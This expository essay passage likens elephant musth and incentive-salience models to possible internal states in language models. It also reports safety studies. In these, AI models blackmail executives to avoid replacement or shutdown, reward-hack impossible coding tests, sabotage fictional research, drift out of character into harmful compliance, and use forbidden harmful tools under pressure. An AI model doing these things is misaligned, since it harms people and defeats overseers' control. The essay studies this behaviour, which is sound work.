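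There are two other reasons for caution. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not perform a learned action to get salt until they had tasted it while deprived. The instant change seems to be most reliable when the animal reacts to a cue, like the lever, that has come to stand for the reward. A mahout's command is closer to the earlier experiments, since it calls for a learned action. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, their dopamine neurons fell below resting activity in normal conditions but responded strongly after salt depletion. It describes this switch from punishment to reward as unique to salt among foods, so far as is known. Musth doesn't need such a complete reversal, though, because a bull may be mildly interested in fighting all year.

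### A formula for the effect of a bodily state

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea behind the experiment to the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's attraction. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that this attraction varies with the animal's present state, so the smell of bread is more attractive to a hungry person. Psychologists now call a cue's attraction its incentive salience.

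Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into mathematics. They start from the learned value of a situation, V, which is the total reward an animal expects from it on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, such as the moment when a lever appears, and rₜ is the reward associated with that moment. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Everything after the first term is just the discounted value of the next situation, so the same equation has a shorter form:

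V(sₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

In standard models, an animal corrects V a little each time the reward turns out better or worse than it expected. It therefore has to meet the reward again before V can change, and the salt-deprived rats hadn't done so. Zhang and colleagues leave V alone and add a factor κ (kappa) for the body's current state:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ is the incentive salience, or how strongly the situation attracts the animal now. The term r̃(rₜ, κ) is the immediate reward after an adjustment for bodily state, and the adjustment takes one of two forms:

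- multiplying: r̃ = κ × rₜ
- adding: r̃ = rₜ + log κ

When the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1. Both forms then give the learned value, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing and the logarithm of 1 is 0. κ is above 1 when an appetite or a drug makes the reward more attractive, and between 0 and 1 when something like fullness makes it less attractive. Each appetite has its own κ, which is why the salt shortage changed the value of the salt lever but not the sugar lever.

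The additive form is necessary because multiplying a negative value by a positive number can't make it positive. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the learned value of a salt cue fell to about −1.3. With natural logarithms, a κ of 2 adds 0.69, which leaves the cue repulsive at about −0.6. A κ of 5 adds 1.61, which makes it mildly attractive at about 0.3.

A negative multiplier would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. Suppose three salt solutions of increasing strength are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 makes the most disgusting solution the best one. Adding 4 to each value instead gives 3, 2 and 1, so all three become attractive and the mildest is still the favorite. Zhang and colleagues argue that real reversals look more like addition.

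#### How well the model fits

They tested the model on recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that carries reward signals. The salt experiment was like the one with the levers but used tones as cues. Neurons there normally fired strongly at the tone for sugar and not at the tone for salt. After the rats became short of salt, but before they had tasted it again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The recordings don't settle which form of the adjustment is right. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, so a rise from no firing to strong firing could reflect a change from dislike to desire or only from indifference to desire.

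A second test used two cues in a row, followed by sugar. Because κ adjusts only the immediate reward, the model predicts that a change of state should affect the later cue more. With a reward of 10 and γ of 0.9, the earlier cue has a learned value of 9 and the later one a value of 10. Setting κ to 2 leaves the earlier cue at 9 and raises the later one to 20. Zhang and colleagues gave some rats repeated doses of amphetamine, waited a month, and recorded their neurons with and without a fresh dose. The earlier doses and the fresh dose each shifted the neurons' firing toward the later cue, and the two together shifted it further. If musth works the same way, a rival in plain view should affect a bull far more than one he expects to meet later in the day.

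Berridge helped to design both the model and the salt experiment, so the agreement between them is less independent than it looks. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, offer another model in which the pull of a reward is roughly its size times the animal's motivation, defined as the desired level of a resource minus its current level. An animal that wants 10 units of salt and has 4 would value one more unit at 6. If it already had 12, it would value the same unit at −2. This explains the salt reversal, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* similarly ties the value of salt to the body's distance from a set point. Neither approach transfers easily to musth, because a bull who wants to fight or mate isn't making up a shortage. The κ model avoids this problem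 because it has no set point, but it doesn't explain why κ should have one value rather than another.

### A worked example

Suppose a bull can either obey his mahout or challenge a nearby rival, and does whichever attracts him more. Training and experience have made obeying worth 10 to him and challenging worth 2. Musth multiplies the value of challenging but doesn't change the value of obeying. The numbers are invented, and because the formula covers only the pull of a cue, the rule for choosing between actions is an addition to it.

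| Stage | Multiplier (κ) on challenging | Pull of obeying | Pull of challenging | What the bull does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before musth | 1 | 10 | 2 | obeys |
| Early musth | 4 | 10 | 8 | obeys |
| Full musth | 8 | 10 | 16 | challenges the rival |
| After musth | 1 | 10 | 2 | obeys |

The bull's stored values are 10 and 2 in every row, so his training is intact even in full musth and he needs no retraining afterwards. Zhang and colleagues describe this separation as a firewall between motivation and learning. A language model is roughly similar, because its weights stay fixed while its activations change.

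In early musth the pull of challenging has quadrupled, but the bull still behaves as before because he switches only when the multiplier passes 5. A keeper who judged him by his obedience alone would see a sudden breakdown, even though the pull had been rising steadily. The Oregon keepers saw a more gradual decline, which a less rigid rule for choosing would produce. If the bull's chance of obeying equals obeying's share of the total pull, he obeys 83% of the time before musth, 56% in early musth and 38% in full musth.

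The example can also reproduce Babul's different behavior with different men. Suppose obeying an occasional handler is worth 10, and obeying a mahout who works with the bull every day is worth 20. With a multiplier of 8, challenging is worth 16, so the bull defies the occasional handler and obeys the mahout. Outside musth he obeys both, so nobody would notice that one relationship was weaker.

If musth also reduces the bull's appetite, as it usually did for the oldest Oregon bull, food rewards may lose half their value. Obeying a man who relies on them would then be worth 5, and a multiplier of only 2.5 would be enough to tempt the bull away. Offering more of the same food would be a poor way to regain his obedience.

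The two forms of the adjustment give different results for a bull that has been punished for challenging others. If punishment has lowered the stored value of challenging from 2 to −2, multiplying by 8 gives −16, so musth would make the bull avoid his rival even more. With the additive form, a κ above about 7.4 makes challenging attractive again, although κ would need to be much larger for challenging to outweigh a command worth 10. The rats approached a lever they had learned to avoid, which is a reason to take the additive result seriously and not to rely on punishment given outside musth.

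### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially in Hot Springs, Arkansas, for shows, museums and television. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species when they described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). The animals learned their tasks readily, but many then gradually drifted into other behavior.

One pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. At first it worked quickly and neatly, but over weeks it began to drop each coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and push it again. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Pig after pig developed the same habit. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together and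 dipping them into the box, as raccoons do with food. In another display, at least 20% of the chickens meant to peck a plastic capsule off a slide began dragging capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, which earned them nothing.

Breland and Breland named this instinctive drift. Their general principle was that when an animal has a strong instinctive behavior close to the trained one, the trained behavior will drift toward the instinct as training continues, even if the animal loses food by it. They had first suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the problem worse.

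This last observation links drift to the salt experiment. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that the misbehavior appeared before the food arrived, in response to things that originally meant nothing to the animal, and that this resembles learning to associate a cue with food more than learning which action brings food. A coin that regularly comes before food becomes something to root at, just as the lever that signaled salt became something to gnaw. If so, a hungrier pig should find the coin more attractive and carry it less efficiently, as the Brelands found.

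Drift is only an analogy for musth, though. The pigs' trouble could start without any change in their hunger. It grew day by day as training continued, and nothing suggests that it would have passed by itself. It is also hard to say how common drift was, because the Brelands chose their cases "more or less at random" from a great many failures and give few figures. People had trained both Babul and the Brelands' animals without removing the natural behavior of their species. That behavior can gradually replace a trained response, as rooting did in the pigs, but this doesn't explain why a bull's obedience should come back in the autumn.

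### Which explanation fits musth?

Revaluation, the change in the salt-deprived rats, is the most plausible of the four. It allows obedience to return without retraining, and it allows a bull to obey one man but not another. It also gives the hormones a specific role. Zhang and colleagues expect sex, like hunger and thirst, to have its own multiplier. But they tested salt shortage and amphetamine, so applying their formula to testosterone in elephants is an extrapolation.

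Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that had chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and were said to follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to the mountain to find salt again. This fits the idea that how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's needs. But the account is secondhand and concerns salt rather than musth, and the elephants may simply have remembered a good place to go.

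Like other explanations based on drives, the model can become circular, because a large enough κ would explain any attack after the fact. Testosterone is the obvious independent measure for estimating κ, but no single conversion would work for every bull, because the Oregon bulls entered and left musth at very different testosterone levels. A researcher could instead measure how one bull's obedience varies with his testosterone during one musth, then test whether the same relationship predicts his obedience during the next.

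Some learning probably does take place during musth. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, the strength of an animal's motivation also affects how much it learns from an experience. If musth works this way, a bull who defeats a rival at the height of musth may learn more from the victory than he would at another time. In the worked example, if the stored value of challenging rose from 2 to 3, the bull would break away the next year when the multiplier passed 3.3 instead of 5. A breakdown can therefore begin without new learning and still leave a bull harder to handle afterwards.

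The four explanations predict different things about a bull, and keepers could check some of them:

| If this were the main cause | In musth the bull would | A useful response would be |
|---|---|---|
| State-dependent retrieval | respond poorly to most commands, even with no rival nearby | practicing commands during musth |
| Restraint learned in one state | resume things that people had taught him not to do | teaching restraint during musth too |
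| Revaluation | obey until a rival, a female or some other strong attraction appeared | keeping such attractions away, or weakening the musth |
| Instinctive drift | be no worse than before, because the trouble would grow with training | changing the task |

Babul's mahouts already followed the advice in the third row when they kept the other bull in a different part of the forest. But they did it for safety and never compared Babul's obedience with and without a rival nearby. Keepers who work from behind a barrier could make that comparison at much lower risk. They could ask a bull for a familiar movement on two days in the same week of musth, once with another bull's scent near the barrier and once without it, and repeat both tests after musth ended. If he refused only during musth and only when he could smell the rival, that would be good evidence for revaluation. If he refused on both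 musth days, the keepers could next test whether practice during musth helped.

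## Does a language model have anything like a drive state?

A hormone can change what an animal does while its situation stays the same. As the two formulas in the first section showed, no comparable change can happen in a language model with fixed weights. If an assistant behaves differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday, then its context was different, someone changed the model or the software around it, or random sampling gave a different result.

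This argument rules out less than it seems to, because the context holds the whole conversation and not just the latest request. Let W be the weights, c everything earlier in the context, and q the latest request:

probabilities of the next piece of text = f(W, c, q)

Suppose that while the network processes c, it arrives at some internal condition d that affects its answers to many different requests. Leaving aside any facts in c that an answer needs, we could write:

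d = φ(W, c)

probabilities of the next piece of text ≈ F(W, d, q)

The last line has the same three parts as the animal's formula, with W in place of learning, d in place of the drive state and q in place of the situation. A researcher can look for d by holding the request fixed and varying what came before it.

Even a convincing d would differ from musth. Anyone with the weights and the transcript can recreate d, and deleting the transcript removes it. A keeper can't do either with a bull elephant's testosterone. Most effects of earlier text also don't require d. If a user mentions a nut allergy, for example, the model should suggest different recipes afterward, but only because it has used that fact.

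### What can change inside a model

| Change | What it alters | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A longer conversation | the context, and through it the activations | until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context |
| Saved memory | the context of later conversations | until someone deletes the notes |
| Steering | the activations directly | as long as the researcher keeps adding the pattern |
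| Further training | the weights | until more training changes them again |
| Compression | the weights, by rounding them to fewer digits | as long as that copy stays in use |

Steering is the nearest of these to an injection of testosterone, because it changes the internal condition and leaves both the text and the weights alone. At some layer of the network, the researcher replaces the activations h with

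h′ = h + αv

where v is the pattern and α sets its strength. A negative α weakens the pattern. Ordinary users can't do this, so steering shows what a state would do if a model had one. Other evidence has to show that such states arise without a researcher's help.

Further training and compression change a model's weights, which store its trained behavior, so a failure that follows either one isn't clearly a state-dependent breakdown. It can look like one from outside because an assistant often keeps its name when the underlying model changes.

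Saved notes reach a language model only as context, though they might seem the most likely source of a lasting state. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) reviews three systems that add something like motivation to language models, and finds no persistent needs in them. In Generative Agents, which stores and reflects on past experience, apparent goals come from the model's inferences about its memories. In D2A, desires reach the model as text in its prompt. The review proposes a rival design, which could bias it toward stressing what the others lack.

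### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed evidence that something like d exists comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over the stories for all the other emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion (explained in Williams, *Do bots feel bad?*, 2026).

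A pattern found this way might only respond to emotional words. To check, the researchers wrote messages in which a user reported taking Tylenol, and varied only the amount. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger just before the model's reply and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

The patterns also affected the model's choices. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from appealing ones to helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings. The model tended to choose the activity that more strongly activated the patterns for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of these patterns while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option. Steering works rather like κ in the model of incentive salience, because it changes how attractive an option is at the moment of choice without changing what training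 stored.

#### Blackmail

In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic says the released model rarely does this.

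| Pattern | Change by steering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "desperate" | stronger | more blackmail |
| "calm" | stronger | less blackmail |
| "calm" | weaker | extreme responses, including threats in capital letters |
| "anger" | moderately stronger | more blackmail |
| "anger" | much stronger | the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage |
| "nervous" | weaker | more blackmail |

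In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) cite findings that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%.

The "nervous" result resembles the case of the hand-reared stag, which may be dangerous partly because it has lost its fear of people. A failure can come from lacking a restraining state as well as from having a driving one. The "anger" result shows that strengthening one of these patterns doesn't always produce more of the same behavior. In the worked example, a larger multiplier always pushed the bull further toward challenging his rival, whereas more "anger" eventually produced a different kind of act. Working independently of Anthropic, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that the effects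 of steering with emotions don't rise steadily with its strength, and that some emotions improved a model's abilities and its safety.

Pleasantness doesn't explain the blackmail either. Williams points out that steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced it.

#### Desperation during impossible tasks

In another test, the model was given coding tasks with checks that no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on lists without that property. This is reward hacking, as defined earlier.

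The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating. It subsided once the cheating solution passed the tests. Nobody was steering the model in this run, so these changes came from the task. In separate runs, steering toward "desperate" increased cheating and steering toward "calm" reduced it.

When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen no sign of the state, so Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns themselves.

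This is better evidence than a striking transcript. The researchers derived the patterns from stories unrelated to blackmail or coding, so the patterns indicate the state independently of the bad behavior, as a hormone test does for musth. The researchers also set the state directly, and the failures followed.

Steering shows that a pattern can cause a behavior, but not how much the pattern contributes without steering. Williams describes a study in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracked which tasks a model preferred. Steering with it changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B but not of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing it hardly changed the model's natural choices. The observations from unsteered runs help with this problem for the "desperate" pattern, but Anthropic chose which runs to show, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the company doesn't publish Claude's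 weights.

#### A local state

Anthropic describes the patterns as mainly "local", meaning that they represent the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, so they don't amount to a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, the patterns follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends.

In the coding run, "desperate" quickly subsided when the shortcut passed, even though the failed attempts were still in the context. If it had simply built up with the text, it would have stayed high. The closest parallel in an animal is perhaps alarm, which fades when the threat has gone, whereas musth lasts for weeks whether or not a rival is in sight.

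Williams also reviews a candidate with broader effects. Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to walk through a maze in which some tiles earned a reward and others a penalty. They extracted one activation pattern for walks that ended on a good tile and another for walks that ended on a bad one. Steering toward the bad-tile pattern made the model refuse more requests, express less confidence in its factual answers, and interrupt sound reasoning with repeated self-doubt. The same steering worked on a copy that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used something the model already had.

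This pattern looks more like a drive state than "desperate" does because it affects so many unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of how well the model is doing at its goals. Williams objects that a cool-headed chess player can track a losing position without feeling much about it. An estimate of failure also doesn't push toward any particular goal the way hunger pushes toward food.

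### Anxiety on a questionnaire

Three years before the Anthropic study, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety. Six models answered it consistently, with scores comparable to people's. Prompts meant to cause anxiety raised these scores and the models' scores on a test of biases such as racism and ageism. Measured bias increased as the text became more anxious.

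In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues tried to bring the scores back down. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. The model rated 20 statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. The researchers presented each statement alone, after a first-person story of a traumatic experience, or after such a story followed by a relaxation exercise.

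| Text before the questionnaire | Average score | What the score would mean in a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | no or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | high anxiety |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | moderate anxiety, close to high |

A story about military combat raised the score most, to an average of 77.2. The most soothing exercise, which ChatGPT had written for chatbots, brought the average down to 35.6. Neutral text raised the score less than the stories did and lowered it less than the exercises did. The reported average of 44.4 is slightly off, because the individual scores in the paper's table average 45.3, but this doesn't affect the pattern.

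These scores are weak evidence for a state. The researchers sent each of the 20 statements as a separate request and repeated the story every time, so nothing carried over from one answer to the next. This is like giving a bull a fresh injection before every command. GPT-4 may also have answered as the narrator, since the stories were in the first person and the instructions asked about its "current state". Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for what the model reports. The bias test that Coda-Forno and colleagues used is more informative, because the anxious text wasn't about bias.

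Emotional text can also change a model's answers for ordinary reasons. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested newer models with questions from imaginary patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm. Some patients feared a rupture and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with sympathy in 85% of its answers to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of its answers to those who feared the treatment. GPT-5.4 cited medical guidelines in 56% and 38% of its answers to the same two groups. A tactful doctor might vary in the same way without being anxious, so these differences alone don't show that the models were in an anxious state.

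#### How long an emotion stays detectable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how long a user's emotion remains detectable in a model's activations. They trained small classifiers to recognize the emotion, then applied them at different points in replies of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). In two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, the classifiers could detect the emotion for hundreds of tokens, but the signal gradually faded. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. The classifiers detected the user's emotion, not the model's, and the results don't show that it influenced what the model wrote.

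Their experiment with standing instructions comes closer to a mood. Without any instruction, Qwen3-4B replied sadly to 56% of sad messages, and about half of its sad replies were to sad messages. With a one-line instruction that it was very emotional, it replied sadly to 95% of sad messages, but only 15% of its sad replies were to sad messages. The instruction had made its replies to all sorts of messages sadder.

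Such an instruction can last for a whole conversation because it stays in the context, but whoever wrote it can read and delete it. Telling the model to stay calm had little effect, perhaps because its training had already made it fairly calm.

### Drift away from the Assistant

A model can also move away from its trained character over a conversation without being told to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant and a ghost, and recorded its average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over the characters from the model's activations when it answered as its ordinary self. The difference is a direction in the activations, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it is a single number that measures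 how close the model is to its default character.

Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their default character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. In one such case, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind.

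#### Is drift a state or a reaction?

Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. Drift would then be more like a reaction to a cue than a mood that builds up.

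The figures don't quite establish this. Messages in a therapy conversation resemble one another, so a message may predict the model's position only because it shows what kind of conversation it comes from. A mood that began early and lasted would produce similar figures.

Another of their experiments separates the two explanations better because it keeps the request the same and varies what came before. They combined the 275 characters with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 openings, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further an opening had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful requests. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the model's position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

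So something did carry over from one turn to the next, but each opening had told the model to play a character, and that instruction was still in the context when the harmful request arrived. "Demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel", although both moved the model about equally far from the Assistant. The model's distance from its default character therefore leaves out much of what matters.

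The movement can reverse. When one prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, it complied with several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range on the axis and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. As with Babul, trained behavior partly came back without retraining.

#### Holding a model near its default character

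Lu and colleagues also found a way to limit drift by setting a floor under the model's position. At certain layers, they replaced the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the floor. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. If the model's position is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, which is less than 0, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, it is already above the floor, so the formula changes nothing.

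This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a dangerous character, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it is more like giving a bull a drug that lowers his testosterone than like retraining him.

This work may not generalize far, because the users were simulated and none of the three models was among the most capable available. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the study isn't fully independent of the one on emotions, although the models came from other companies.

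Earlier work suggests that drift may also have a simpler cause. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. Li and colleagues set the model's persona in its opening instructions and, according to Lu and colleagues, attributed the drift to the model giving those instructions less weight as the conversation grows.

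In the earlier example of the bull, this would be like obeying becoming less attractive while fighting stays as attractive as before. The bull could disobey in the same way, but weakening its drive would be the wrong remedy. Repeating the instructions would make more sense.

### What an animal's state does that a model's doesn't

An animal's needs affect its behavior even when nothing around it signals them. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), an engineering paper that draws on neuroscience, describes a brain circuit that can start an animal exploring without any outside cue. A language model, by contrast, computes only when a program gives it a context.

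The closest thing to a bodily shortage in the emotion study was a model running low on tokens late in a coding session. The "desperate" pattern activated when the model registered that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it had left to work with. The shortage was real, but it seems to have affected the model because information about the budget reached it as text. In the salt-deprived rats, the shortage itself changed how they responded to the lever, without any such information.

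Animal states also reorganize many processes at once. Goldenberg and Gross describe how fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and affects memory. These changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behavior. They argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each run of the network has the same fixed structure and an emotion pattern influences the output only as any other feature of the context would.

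Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration fits Anthropic's finding that the patterns are local, but their claim about attention goes beyond the evidence. Which parts of its context a language model draws on depends on the context itself, so a fixed network doesn't rule out something like narrowed attention. Williams found no tests in the three main studies he reviewed of whether these patterns bias a model's attention, memory or judgment, as moods do in people and animals, so those studies don't justify treating the effect as absent, as Goldenberg and Gross do.

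Engineers could still build an AI system with a drive. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes simulated agents with internal variables that each have a set point, such as a desired level of energy. An agent's drive measures how far those variables are from their set points, and its actions depend on its internal state as well as its surroundings. Such an agent could behave differently in identical surroundings, as Babul did. Ordinary chat assistants have no such variables.

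### A working drive or a learned picture of one?

People who accept all these experimental results can still disagree about what the patterns are. They could be the functional equivalent of drives or emotions, because they respond to circumstances and push behavior in recognizable directions. Another interpretation is that they are representations of human emotion that the model learned from text and don't reflect any need of its own.

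*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that models already have functional states resembling welfare, that these will become more robust as models acquire more coherent goals, and that they matter for safety. It cites a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tries to separate pain from negative experience in general and to test it against functional criteria. It reports that models act on the harm they represent.

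*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* proposes, among other tests, training a model further to shift its welfare, then giving the new version and the original the same conversation history to see whether they still differ. This is a good test for something that lasts beyond a conversation. But it compares two sets of weights, so any difference it found would be closer to a permanent temperament than to a drive state.

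The most important finding for the other reading is that the same patterns represent the emotions of the user, of Claude and of characters in a story, as Williams emphasizes. They might therefore work like beliefs about how someone feels, including the character the model is playing. An actor has to keep track of a character's pain to portray it, but can do so without being hurt.

The origin of the patterns supports this view. Anthropic found that they come from pretraining, where some representation of anger makes it easier to predict what an angry customer will write. A model can learn how people's needs affect what they write without having needs itself.

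Williams doesn't think this settles the matter, because people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's, and another part of the network might mark an emotion as the model's own. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish states that function like pleasure and displeasure, but he leaves the question open.

Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that an animal chooses actions that reduce its drives, which suggests another way to check for a drive state. The "desperate" pattern fell after the model cheated, which looks like relief. But passing the tests was also the task, so the fall doesn't show that the model cheated in order to lower the pattern.

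Ren and colleagues, whose study Williams also reviews, gave models a tool for ending a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than others. The models may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate. Nobody in the three main studies tested whether a model acts to change its own internal condition, the way a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

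On present evidence, the learned-representation reading fits the emotion patterns better, because it explains both why they are local and why they apply to everyone in the text. To test this, researchers could give a model an impossible coding task after it had either failed several times at an unrelated translation or written a story about a translator who failed several times. They would adjust the two openings until both activated "desperate" equally strongly just before the coding task began.

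If the model cheated more only after its own failures, something in it would be distinguishing its own desperation from other people's. A developer would then have reason to change the work, for example by letting the model report that a task is impossible. If the story about someone else's desperation led to just as much cheating, representing anybody's desperation would be enough to cause it, and the developer would also have to consider whether the emails and documents the model reads on the job could have the same effect.

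## What sets off breakdowns of trained behavior in AI systems?

Researchers have seen serious failures in otherwise well-behaved models under pressure, on kinds of tasks that safety training didn't cover, after further training, and during very long runs. Further training changes the weights. In the other three cases only the text changes, and the activations change with it, so the failure should disappear when the text does. Most of the studies measure how often a model is misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

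### Pressure

The blackmail test in the emotion study is one of the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic introduced in 2025. An agent is a model that can act, for example by sending emails or running programs, as well as answer questions. Anthropic gave models from many developers a job and a goal in a fictional setting, then presented them with a dilemma.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. New leaders with different priorities were about to shut it down, and it could use an affair as leverage, as in the emotion study. The model therefore faced both a threat to itself and a conflict between its assigned goal and its employer's wishes. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they couldn't serve the goal once shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same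 work, *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

Small details of the text also mattered. In a related test, an AI system had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the system had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Some of the model's good behavior seems to have depended on the name, much as some elephants obey only their own mahout.

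*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under pressure that rose in steps. Its 979 scenarios were about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which covers an AI system copying itself, gathering resources or resisting interference. Each scenario ran with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks.

In every task, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful tool that would each finish the job. Its instructions forbade the harmful one and described the damage it would do. The tools were simulated, and the safe one always returned an error message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool rather than to the agent.

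The agent first had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, with up to 12 more turns after each. Under time pressure, for instance, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour. The early messages were automated notices, and later ones came from senior executives and board members. Other messages warned of financial losses, reduced the agent's resources, offered it more influence, threatened to replace it, or told it that hardly anyone would check its actions. A run counted as a failure if the agent used the harmful tool at any point.

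| Model | Failures before any pressure | Failures by the end of the pressure | Failures by the end, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

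In the last column, the researchers changed only the harmful tool's name. The instructions still forbade using it and still described the damage. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 became about four times as likely to use the tool, so the alarming word in its original name must have accounted for much of their restraint.

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time. This looks more like revaluation than failed recall, because the models could still state the rule while finishing the task had come to matter more. GPT-4o failed at pressure level 5.8 on average, compared with 2.5 across all the models. It also gave up on the task at about half of all levels, which was the right thing to do once the safe tool had failed.

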